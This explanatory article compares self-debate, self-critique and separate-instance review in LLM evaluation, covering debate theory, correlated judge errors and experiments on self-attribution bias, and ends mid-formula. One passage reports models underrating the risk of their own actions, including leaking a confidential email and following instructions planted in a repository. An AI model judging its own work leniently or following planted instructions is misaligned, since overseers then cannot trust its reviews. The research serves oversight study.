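# Separate model instances or one: debate, self-critique and genuine disagreement in LLM evaluation

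## Instances, context windows and the protocols compared

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a piece of work, such as an essay or a patch of code, with instructions for assessing it, and returns a verdict. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes pointwise evaluation, in which the judge scores one output against criteria such as factuality, from pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two outputs and explains why. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) adds checklist evaluation, which splits the judgement into many narrow criteria. LLM judges sometimes agree with human raters about as closely as the raters agree with one another, but small changes in how the instructions are worded can change the verdict.

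Some designers try to make a verdict more reliable by having the model argue both sides first. In single-instance self-debate, one model writes a critique, a defence and a judgement in a single response or conversation. Other designs run the critic, the defender and the judge as separate copies of the model and pass text between them, which takes more calls and some software to connect them. Whether the separate copies really disagree, or only appear to at greater length, depends a good deal on what each role can read.

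### Weights, context and instances

A model can draw on its weights, which are numbers set in training that stay the same from one use to the next, and on its context, the text currently in front of it. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls what the weights hold "parametric memory". Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. On current flagship Claude models, the window holds up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

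An instance is one run of a model with its own context window. In a conversation, the application resends the whole history with every turn, including the model's earlier responses. Two instances of one model have the same knowledge, habits and blind spots because they have the same weights, but neither has access to the other's conversation unless somebody copies text across.

Asking a model to "review what you just wrote" thus shows the reviewer the draft and everything that led up to it. How much that includes depends on the model. Many models write out private reasoning before they answer. By default, Anthropic keeps this reasoning in the context window for later turns on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models and on Sonnet 4.6 and later, but removes it on earlier Opus and Sonnet models. The same request for a self-review can therefore give a newer model its old reasoning and an older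 model only the finished text, so results from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

A new conversation may still include material from earlier ones, because some products save notes from one conversation and insert them at the start of another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reads instruction files from the project folder, and Anthropic describes a later instance reading what an earlier one wrote. A reviewer in a new session may therefore begin with the author's own notes. An isolated context, by contrast, contains only what the designer passes in. Tools for building one are now common. Anthropic explains that a subagent in Claude Code, a helper that the main conversation can call, runs in its own context window with its own instructions. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, it can also run on a different model.

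### Four degrees of separation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of asking a model to assess an action: within the response that produced it, in a later turn of the same conversation, and in a new context where the user's message contains the action. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. A fourth arrangement uses a different model as well as a new context. In their survey of self-correction, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish same-model from cross-model correction.

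| Arrangement | What the critic can read | What the defender can read | What the judge can read | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same response | The request, the draft and any reasoning before it | All of that, plus the critique | All of that, plus the defence | One set, one pass |
| Later turn of the same conversation | The conversation so far, on some models with the earlier private reasoning | The same, plus the critique | The same, plus the critique and the defence | One set |
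| New context, same model | What the designer passes in: the work, usually with the request | The work, the request and the critique | The work and the request, with or without the two arguments | Identical copies |
| New context, different model | As in the row above | As in the row above | As in the row above | Different for at least one role |

In the top two rows, nobody can withhold anything from a later role. In the bottom two, the designer chooses what each role can read and can, for example, have the judge score the work before it sees any argument. The bottom two rows differ from each other only in how the model doing the reading was trained.

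Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, built a method on the third row, in which a new session reviews the finished work and receives nothing else. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song describes a reviewer in a fresh context as producing findings according to P(findings | artifact), where the artifact is the work under review. A reviewer in the old conversation produces them according to P(findings | artifact, G), where G is the transcript of how the work came about. Removing G is a separate change from withholding the original request, which Song calls information restriction. Cross-Context Review drops both the transcript and the request, so comparing it with ordinary self-review does not show which omission made the difference.

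A different model (the fourth row) may bring different blind spots, but this isn't guaranteed. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models look for them. The errors that separate Claude sessions found overlapped by 52.2% (errors common to both sets, as a share of all those in either), compared with 37–46% between Claude and the other models. Using another model therefore added some variety, but less than the phrase "independent reviewer" suggests. The evidence is also weak, because the paper is a single-author preprint without peer review, and Song could not verify the surviving same-model records against raw model output. Changing the model also changes the reviewer's skill. One set of UT Austin teaching slides includes the caution that "The new context is not automatically smarter." Another makes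 a similar distinction between the two methods, using a fresh start to remove the builder's anchoring on its own diagnosis and a second model to challenge a blind spot of the model family.

The table combines two kinds of separation that can occur independently: separating the reviewer from the production of the work, and separating the reviewing roles from each other. Only the second matters for a judge that scores someone else's essay, because the judge has no history of producing it. Both matter for a coding model that reviews its own patch.

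Separate model calls can still share context. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) proposes a design in which each debater responds to the whole debate so far and the judge reads the same record. After a round or two, the debaters and judge have nearly the same text in context and differ mainly in their instructions.

### One function under three protocols

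The following illustration is invented, verdicts included, and serves only to show where information travels. A user asks for a function that counts the days of a booking from the first day to the last, both included. A model returns this Python code, with the explanation that subtracting the dates gives the number of days:

```python
def days_booked(first, last):
    return (last - first).days
```

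The function is off by one. It returns 2 for a booking from 3 to 5 March, which covers three days. A judge has to score the function from 0 to 10.

**Self-debate in one call.** The model that wrote the function generates a critique, a defence and a score in a single response. Suppose the critique, which comes straight after the model's own explanation of the subtraction, is that the function never checks whether its inputs are dates. The defence is that the calling code already does this. After weighing these two paragraphs about input checks, the model gives the function an 8. A good model would often spot the missing day even in this arrangement. But the same generation pass produces both the objection and the answer to it, and the score is based only on that exchange.

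**Fresh-context review.** A new instance receives the request and the function, without the explanation. It works through 3 to 5 March, gets 2 where the request implies 3, and gives a score of 3. This also takes one call, in a new session. The reviewer would have had trouble judging the function without the request, because hotels count nights and the code does that correctly. It is a bug only because the request says "both included", so isolating a reviewer to reduce bias can also remove evidence.

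**Critic, defender and judge as separate instances.** The critic receives the request and the function and reports the March example. The defender receives the same material plus the critique, with instructions to defend the code, and argues that bookings are conventionally counted in nights. The judge reads everything, finds "both included" in the request and gives a score of 3. This protocol takes three calls, each containing the request and the function. CourtEval, an evaluation system with courtroom roles, works roughly this way. With a fourth call, the designer could have another instance of the judge score the function before the debate. The difference between the two scores would show how far the debate moved the verdict. A model can also write a first score within a single response, but that score is then in its context when it writes the second.

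The defender in this example objected to the critique because it was instructed to, and it would have defended a correct function just as readily. The fact that it objected is therefore not evidence about the code.

### Debate before a judge and exchange before a vote

Debate between copies of one model began as a training proposal in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which sought a way for people to supervise systems whose work they could not check directly. Two agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by self-play, as the Go program AlphaZero did. A novice cannot assess a move by AlphaZero, but can read the score if another copy plays the countermoves to the end of the game. The central claim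 is that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

In 2023, researchers moved the idea from training to prompting, using finished models and no human judge. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model draft an answer, write feedback on it and revise, in a loop. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the loop improved results by about 20 percentage points on average. It gained almost nothing in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found that generating reliable feedback was the bottleneck elsewhere too. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone had solved this problem, except in tasks with unusually favourable properties.

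Self-Refine has become the standard example of self-critique in one context, and Song classes it as a single-session method, but its equations fit that description only in part. At step *t* the feedback call receives only its instructions, the task *x* and the current draft *y*<sub>t</sub>, while the revising call receives the task and every draft and piece of feedback so far. The critic is therefore closer to a fresh-context reviewer than to a model that rereads its own conversation, so a result for Self-Refine is poor evidence about critique in a later turn of the same conversation.

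Liang and colleagues argued that self-reflection suffers from "degeneration of thought", meaning that once a model is confident in an answer, further reflection produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They proposed a debate between an affirmative and a negative debater, with a judge that can end it early. On 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 alone scored 51.0%. Both models are now several generations old.

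Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, used "debate" for a quite different protocol. Several copies of ChatGPT, usually three, answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and updates its own. Accuracy on arithmetic problems was 67.0% for a single instance, 69.0% for a majority vote without any exchange of answers, and 81.8% for this protocol. There is no judge, and no instance is told to oppose another.

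Later authors have had to say which of the two senses they mean. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses the "deliberative" sense of Du and colleagues rather than the adversarial sense of Irving and of Liang, and does not claim that its agents argue or persuade. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, Meiklejohn (2026) calls the two patterns convergent and adversarial, and complains that the early literature treated such structures as interchangeable.

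The protocols are not interchangeable as evidence, mainly because they fail in different ways. Adversarial debate depends on a judge who can tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. Liang and colleagues found that an LLM judge favoured the debater that ran on the same model as itself, which cannot happen in a protocol without a judge. Cooperative exchange ends in consensus or a vote, so it fails when instances adopt one another's mistakes. If exchanging answers beats voting on arithmetic, that does not show that a critic and a defender will help a judge score an essay, and a failure of exchange is not evidence against having them argue before a judge. Panels are a third protocol, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests panels of different models separately from ChatEval, a debate among agents that all derive from one model.

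### What makes a disagreement genuine

Any of these protocols can produce text in which two sides differ. Three tests help to decide whether the difference means anything.

**Did each participant form its judgement before seeing the others'?** In the protocol of Du and colleagues, the opening answers pass this test because each instance answers before reading the others' answers. The negative debater of Liang and colleagues fails because it speaks after the affirmative side, with a prompt that already says it disagrees. Separate instances make it possible to pass, but whether a given system does depends on the order of the calls. Self-debate in a single response cannot pass in the strict sense, because each role continues the text of the one before.

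Disagreement between two judges is informative when a verdict is more likely to be wrong if they disagree than if they agree. Suppose two judges each return pass or fail and each err on 20% of items. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of items, and each is wrong on half of those. When they agree, their shared verdict is wrong only about 6% of the time. If they instead err on exactly the same items, they never disagree, and their shared verdict is wrong 20% of the time. Judges with identical weights tend towards this second case. Using different models may not make the errors fully independent. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both erred on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

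Assigned disagreement fails this test. If a prompt forces opposition on every item, *D* always occurs and P(*E* | *D*) equals P(*E*), so the judge can learn only from the content of the arguments. Those arguments can still be useful, because an instruction to object makes a model search for objections. The gain from 27.5% to 37.0% in the arithmetic experiment came from a debate of this type. However, a count of disagreements proves little. Liang and colleagues forced both methods through five rounds and recorded more disagreement in debate than in self-reflection, but only the debate had a participant instructed to disagree.

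**Do instances change their answers for good reasons?** An instance that changes its answer may have found a flaw in its own working, or it may have conformed, adopting a peer's answer whatever its merit. Du and colleagues give an example in which the two are hard to tell apart. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance reached a total of 225 gems by guessing, while the other correctly calculated 595. After reading the second solution, the first instance corrected its number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and arrived at 560. One round later, it said it agreed with the other instance and gave 595. The correction of the rubies looks like a response to an argument. The final change could be simple conformity, even though it led to the right answer.

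The same paper describes its instances as relatively "agreeable", perhaps because they were trained on human feedback, and reports that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Agreement at the end of an exchange is therefore weak evidence that any instance found an error. To tell whether instances were persuaded by reasons or simply conformed, an experimenter needs their answers from before the exchange and enough cases in which the other instances were wrong.

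## What theory says about splitting a debate across contexts

Splitting a debate across instances restricts what each role can read. A basic result in information theory implies that this restriction can never help a model that uses its context perfectly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses this result to explain why one model with the full context should do at least as well as several that pass messages, but it allows an exception for models that use their context badly. Much of the theoretical case for separate contexts depends on how widely that exception applies.

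### A perfect reader loses nothing by seeing everything

In Tran and Kiela's argument, *Y* is the correct answer and *C* is the full context of a single model, including its reasoning so far. *M* is the messages that instances in a multi-agent system pass to one another. A process *g* produces these messages from the context, possibly with random sampling, so *M* = *g*(*C*). Since *g* depends on the answer only through *C*, the three form a chain, *Y* – *C* – *M*.

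The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *X*) measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. According to the data processing inequality, processing a text cannot add information about something outside it:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

In the booking example, the deciding fact is "both included". If a message omits it, no later role can recover it from that message.

Let *P*<sub>e</sub>(*X*) be the lowest error rate that any decision rule could achieve from *X* alone. Whatever rule a judge uses to decide from *M*, a reader of *C* can achieve the same error rate by generating the message that the pipeline would have produced and applying that rule to it. Therefore *P*<sub>e</sub>(*C*) ≤ *P*<sub>e</sub>(*M*).

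The same inequality applies to fresh-context review. Here *C* is the request, the work and the transcript of how the work was produced, while *M* is just the request and the work. A perfect reviewer would do at least as well with the transcript as without it, because it could ignore the transcript.

However, *P*<sub>e</sub> is a minimum over all possible decision rules, including rules that no existing model can carry out. The inequality holds even if the second instance is a much better model, since a perfect reader of *C* could compute whatever that model would. It therefore doesn't show that a weak model gains nothing from a strong reviewer. The copying step is also hard for a real model. To imitate a reviewer that never saw the production history, the model would have to read the history and then write what it would have written without it. It can be prompted to do this, but the history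 is still in its input.

### Does bias towards one's own work count as bad reading?

Tran and Kiela model imperfect reading with an effective context, *C̃*<sub>α</sub> = *T*<sub>α</sub>(*C*), where α is the level of degradation. The transformation *T* can be anything that makes relevant information harder to recover, such as deleting, masking or replacing words, or adding distracting sentences. As α rises, *I*(*Y*; *C̃*<sub>α</sub>) falls or stays level. By the data processing inequality, *M* still can't contain more information about *Y* than *C* does, but it can contain more than *C̃*<sub>α</sub>. A pipeline can therefore outperform a single model if its messages preserve more information than the single model extracts. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, a chain of instances did overtake a single one when the input was heavily corrupted.

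Tran and Kiela define the messages as a function of the original context *C*, but some instance usually has to read that context to write them. If it reads as badly as the single model does, the messages depend on *C̃*<sub>α</sub>, and the inequality favours the single model again. Fresh-context review avoids this problem because ordinary software, rather than a model, can copy the work into a new conversation and leave out the rest.

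It is unclear whether self-attribution bias is a kind of degradation. Tran and Kiela corrupted the input text, whereas a model that reviews its own draft has the text intact. Extending their exception to this bias is an inference from their definition that they did not test.

The definition is broad enough to allow the extension. A model's explanation of its own faulty draft resembles a distractor because it is on topic but misleading. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* describes degeneration of thought, which would be an extreme case. A review that comes out the same whether the draft is right or wrong contains no information about the draft, no matter how much is in the context.

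But bias does not always remove information. Suppose a model gives its own work exactly two points more than it would give the same work from anyone else, on a scale with no upper limit. The scores are too high, but their order and spacing are unchanged, and a designer who knows the offset can subtract it. Bias removes information when it flattens the scores, for example by giving every draft a pass. An average gap between self-review and fresh review therefore does not by itself establish degradation in Tran and Kiela's sense. That would take evidence that self-review separates good work from bad less well. Even then, a fresh context helps on balance only if the flattening removes more information than the omitted history would have provided.

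### Exchanging answers without improving them

The data processing argument compares the information available to readers but does not cover what happens over several rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models those rounds for the cooperative protocol of Du and colleagues, in which instances answer, read one another's answers and update.

In the model, each instance has a positive number for every possible answer, which works like a count of the evidence for that answer. The instance gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. (Formally, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then draws an answer from those probabilities.) After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for every instance that gave that answer, including itself.

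In an invented example, three identical instances each start with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, 1.8 of their three answers are correct. After one exchange, each instance adds the three answers to its counts, and the expected count for the correct answer is 4.8 out of 8, which is still 60%. A single debate can raise the probability to 75% if all three answers are right, or lower it to 37.5% if all three are wrong, but these changes cancel out on average over many debates.

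A sequence whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that each instance's belief in the correct answer is one:

E[*p*<sub>t</sub> | counts at *t* − 1] = *p*<sub>t−1</sub>

So exchanging answers does not by itself raise expected accuracy in this model. Voting does, because it combines separate answers without changing any of them. In the invented case, a majority vote on the three initial answers is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% if the instances exchange answers once before voting. The exchange makes their beliefs vary more from one debate to the next, and in this case the vote loses slightly more accuracy in debates that go badly than it gains in those that go well.

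Choi and colleagues also prove that the accuracy of a vote approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, provided the correct answer is more likely than any other single answer, even if its probability is below half. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding voters makes the vote more likely to choose it. Their general guarantee is loose for small groups because it applies only above *K*/Δ² voters, where *K* is the number of options and Δ is the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. For four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that means more than 100 voters.

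The martingale result requires each instance's belief to equal the average belief of the instances it reads, including itself. This condition holds when identical instances all read one another, and when each instance reads only its own previous answer, which Choi and colleagues describe as iterative self-refinement. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer exchanging answers to revising alone, or the reverse. The condition can fail when instances are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours. The analysis does not cover instances that respond in turn or a judge that decides between them.

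The counting rule is the model's most consequential assumption. An instance adds one to an answer's count whether the answer comes with a careful proof or is a guess. Because instances never assess what they read, reading unsurprisingly doesn't improve them on average.

Real models follow the theorem only roughly. Choi and colleagues tracked the mean accuracy of five instances over five rounds and found it essentially flat. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on medical questions was 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which looks more like a steady loss than a neutral process. The curves also begin after the first exchange. On arithmetic, a single instance averaged 81.4% and the five debating instances averaged 54.0% in round one, so the largest change seems to have come before the curve starts.

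Voting scored higher than debate for both small models tested. Across seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5-7B instance averaged 72.1%, the best of nine debate configurations 73.8% and a vote among five instances 76.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Both models date from 2024, but voting and debate also scored within two points of each other in a check with three GPT-4 instances on four benchmarks. The experiment gives little evidence about evaluation, because only one of the seven benchmarks is a judging task, which is to choose the better of two responses. A single Qwen instance was right 47.7% of the time on that task, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

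Results from Choi and colleagues cast doubt on some earlier gains from debate. When they used Du and colleagues' answer-extraction code on school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. After they told the instances to state final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Part of the apparent benefit of debate may have come from software that failed to find correct answers in the text.

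### Adding the ability to assess an argument

The counting rule leaves out the reason most people would want a debate, which is that a participant might recognise a good argument. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, added a term for this. An instance's new counts are now

α<sub>t</sub> = α<sub>t−1</sub> + β<sub>t−1</sub> + *w c*<sub>t</sub>

where *c* is the tally of answers it read, *w* is the weight it gives to the tally, and β is its private critique, the evidence it adds after assessing the discussion for itself. The critique has an advantage, δ, if it assigns more weight to the correct answer than the instance's existing belief would. Under the same condition as before, the expected belief changes by δ divided by the new total of the counts. With δ = 0, the martingale returns.

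If the critique in the invented case adds two units of evidence, the total rises to 10. An instance that repeats its existing belief puts 1.2 of the two units on the correct answer, so its expected belief stays at 60%. If the critique puts both units on the correct answer, δ is 0.8 and the expected belief rises to 68%. If it puts only 0.4 units there, the expected belief falls to 52%.

The total grows every round, so a constant advantage moves the belief less each time. The guaranteed gain therefore increases only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. As the instances read increasingly similar text, their answers also become more correlated, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve early and then level off or decline.

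In this model, separate contexts can raise an instance's expected accuracy only through δ. If an LLM assesses its own earlier answer too kindly, δ should be higher when the answer is presented as someone else's. That is again an inference, because the equations have no term for who wrote an answer. Liu and colleagues instead raise δ by training. They sample several answers from one LLM, put two of them into a single prompt and reward the LLM for reaching the correct conclusion. They report that this improved debate on mathematics benchmarks for Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Since both answers share one context during training, useful critique does not by itself require separate contexts.

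### Why copies of one model settle on the same answer

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, reach a more pessimistic result from different assumptions. They assume that a model infers a latent concept (an underlying idea) from the text it reads, then generates its answer from that concept. The model scores each concept by multiplying together how well the concept fits the question and how well it fits each response from the previous round.

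Because the likelihoods multiply, repeated responses can shift the odds substantially. Suppose the question alone favours the right interpretation by 2 to 1, and three responses are each twice as likely under the wrong one. The combined odds become 2 to 8, or 1 to 4 against the right interpretation. But if all three responses come from one misconception in the shared weights, they should count as a single piece of evidence, which would make the odds even.

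Estornell and Liu prove that when all instances are identical, the probability that the leading concept changes from one round to the next tends to zero as the number of instances grows. They also show that a large enough block of similar responses outweighs both the dissenting responses and the question itself. Expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more instances share a misconception. The first two results concern very large groups, so they indicate a tendency but do not predict how three or five instances will behave.

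This is consistent with Choi and colleagues, since average accuracy over many questions can stay level while each debate settles on whichever answer was ahead early. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) predicts that a group may shift to a collective bias abruptly. In its model, which draws on the physics of social dynamics, this happens once conformity passes a threshold that depends on the LLMs' initial bias and on noise such as sampling temperature.

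As one remedy, Estornell and Liu propose passing only the most dissimilar responses to the next round. They prove that this lowers the chance of the debate ending on a shared error when at least half the instances hold it. However, the filter can only choose among existing responses, and copies of one model may not produce many different ones.

### Three judges who make the same mistakes

Judges can also err together without ever reading each other's verdicts. Take three judges who each return pass or fail, err on 20% of items and decide by majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

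3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If the three judges always err on the same items, the majority is wrong 20% of the time and the second and third judges add nothing. For a case in between, suppose that all three share a single draw, right or wrong, with probability 0.6 and draw independently otherwise. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.6, and the majority is wrong 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10.4%, or about 16.2%, of the time.

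| Number of judges | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.6 | Always wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14.3% | 20% |
| Very many | Near 0% | 12% | 20% |

Adding judges cannot bring the error rate in the middle column below 12%, because that is how often the shared draw is wrong. Correlated errors also make agreement less reliable. A unanimous verdict from three judges is wrong about 1.5% of the time when their errors are independent, compared with about 15% at a correlation of 0.6.

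Liu and colleagues give a formula for the effective number of voters, *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their answers. Three judges at ρ = 0.6 count as about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more judges at the same correlation never raises the effective number above 1.7. The error bound they derive from the formula exceeds 100% for three such judges, so the effective number is more useful as a rule of thumb than as a guarantee.

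### How correlated the errors are

The 60% agreement on wrong answers that Song cites comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, where two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

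This 60% differs from the correlation of 0.6 in the example. It covers only cases where both models are wrong, whereas the correlation depends on how often both are wrong. With a pass-or-fail verdict, two judges who are both wrong always agree, so the leaderboard rates cannot be converted into ρ.

A third dataset in the same paper comes closer. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with their own hand labels for 450 pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. This may overstate how much error the models share, because the ratings are subjective and every model appears to err in the same direction wherever the human label is unusual.

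Models that shared a provider or architecture tended to make the same errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated relationship, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

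Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

κ<sub>p</sub> = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models assign to each option, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Zero means no more agreement than independence would produce. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy were also more similar to their peers from other developers.

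Nine judge models in the same study gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They note that this does not establish causation. The models in both papers are well behind the current frontier, and the figures for today's models would be higher if similarity has continued to rise with capability.

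### Same weights in a new context

Both papers compare different models, whereas a debate among copies depends on how often one model repeats its own errors. Choi and colleagues' voting results provide some evidence on this. On arithmetic, a vote among five Qwen2.5-7B instances raised accuracy from 81.4% to 99.0%, so the instances must have made largely different errors. On medical questions, the same vote raised accuracy only from 78.7% to 79.4%, whereas independent errors would have produced at least 93%.

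In the shared-draw model above, the medical result corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.95. The same calculation gives roughly 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.0% with voting. These are rough estimates from 272 questions, and they depend on the assumed form of correlation. They suggest that the same model can provide anything from a fairly useful second opinion to almost none, depending on the model and the task.

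Varying the prompt or the sampling may not help much. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wu and colleagues, who found that code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training set, and that changing the temperature and prompts did not fix this.

Separate contexts keep instances from making the same error because of a shared history. Random slips, such as arithmetic mistakes, differ between instances anyway, and voting can remove many of them. But a false belief that comes from the weights is likely to reappear in each new context. If a model reliably misses off-by-one errors in date code, its critic, defender and judge may all overlook a missing day in a booking function, even if each has its own context.

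## Experiments that change only how a model is shown its own work

A new context can remove the effect of having produced the work, though not a false belief that comes from the model's weights. Several experiments since 2025 have tried to measure this effect. The best-controlled ones keep the model and the work the same and change only where the work appears in the prompt, so any difference in the verdict beyond random variation must come from the presentation.

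### One patch in three positions

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them released in 2025. Their main task used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, with tests that a correct fix has to pass. A model wrote a patch for each bug and rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. They chose bugs that an older Llama model had failed to fix, so that enough patches would fail.

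The models rated the patches in the three ways introduced earlier, using the same scoring guide each time. The wording in the request was "your patch" in the same turn, "the above patch" in a later turn and "a proposed code patch" in a new context.

Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated patches that pass the tests from patches that fail. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would produce 0.5.

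When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when it had written the patch in a previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. This means that GPT-5 would misrank a randomly chosen pair of one passing and one failing patch about 1 time in 100 in a new context, and about 11 times in 100 in the same turn.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a constant bonus for a model's own work would not lower it. Here the order got worse because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones. A designer can't undo this by adjusting the finished ratings, since that would require knowing which patches fail. This kind of information loss allows a fresh context to outperform a fuller one despite the data processing inequality.

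The drop disappeared when the patches came from a different model. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even in the two formats that presented them as Claude's own output. A developer who tests a self-reviewing system on a fixed set of code from elsewhere may therefore miss the problem, which will appear only when the system reviews code it has just written.

Results on other tasks were less consistent. Models also tended to underrate the security risk of code they had written after following malicious instructions planted in a repository. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were between a tenth and a fifth as common. But when the ten models rated the harmfulness of fixed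 answers to ethical questions, which they had not written during the test, only three were more lenient when the answer appeared as their own. The other seven were harsher, by up to 2.4 points for Gemma 3 27B.

All these prompts were short. Khullar and colleagues did not study long working sessions, in which a coding model might spend hundreds of messages defending a design before it reviews the result. The bias could be larger in such sessions, or the model could have more chances to notice its mistakes.

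### Position, authorship and style

Telling a model who wrote a piece of code made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in a new context and said either that the model had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings across these conditions typically stayed within half a point of one another. Ratings shifted by a large amount when the patch appeared in the model's own turn and the model had actually generated it. Khullar and colleagues take this to mean that models recognise their own output in some way, but leave the mechanism to future work.

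So a fresh-context reviewer doesn't need a cover story about where the work came from. A cover story might or might not help inside the old conversation. Instructions such as "judge this fairly" also changed little, but Khullar and colleagues tried them only in the new-context format, where there was little bias to remove.

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs when it chooses among several. Self-preference depends on properties of the text. Khullar and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wataoka and colleagues that traced it to familiarity, finding that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is. A strong model may also pick its own answer simply because that answer is the best one.

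A test for self-preference must compare texts by different authors under the same presentation, whereas a test for self-attribution bias must present the same text in several ways. GPT-5's patches had the same style in all three positions, so a preference for that style cannot explain why the ratings became less accurate.

Moving a draft into a new context removes the cue that the draft is the reviewer's own, but the draft keeps the wording and habits of the model that wrote it. A fresh instance with the same weights may therefore still prefer it to a rival's draft. This matters most when a judge compares two answers and one comes from its own model. Using a different model as judge may help, although Goel and colleagues report that judges also favour models similar to themselves.

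### Errors that a model leaves uncorrected

A similar experiment can test whether a model corrects an error, without asking for a rating. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the model's own output or in the user's message. In the simplest example, a user asked for the sum of 1 and 1. In one version, the model's reply already contained the answer 3, and the model continued from there, ending its turn without comment. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, and the model corrected the sum in a new turn.

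Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − *A*<sub>own</sub> / *A*<sub>user</sub>

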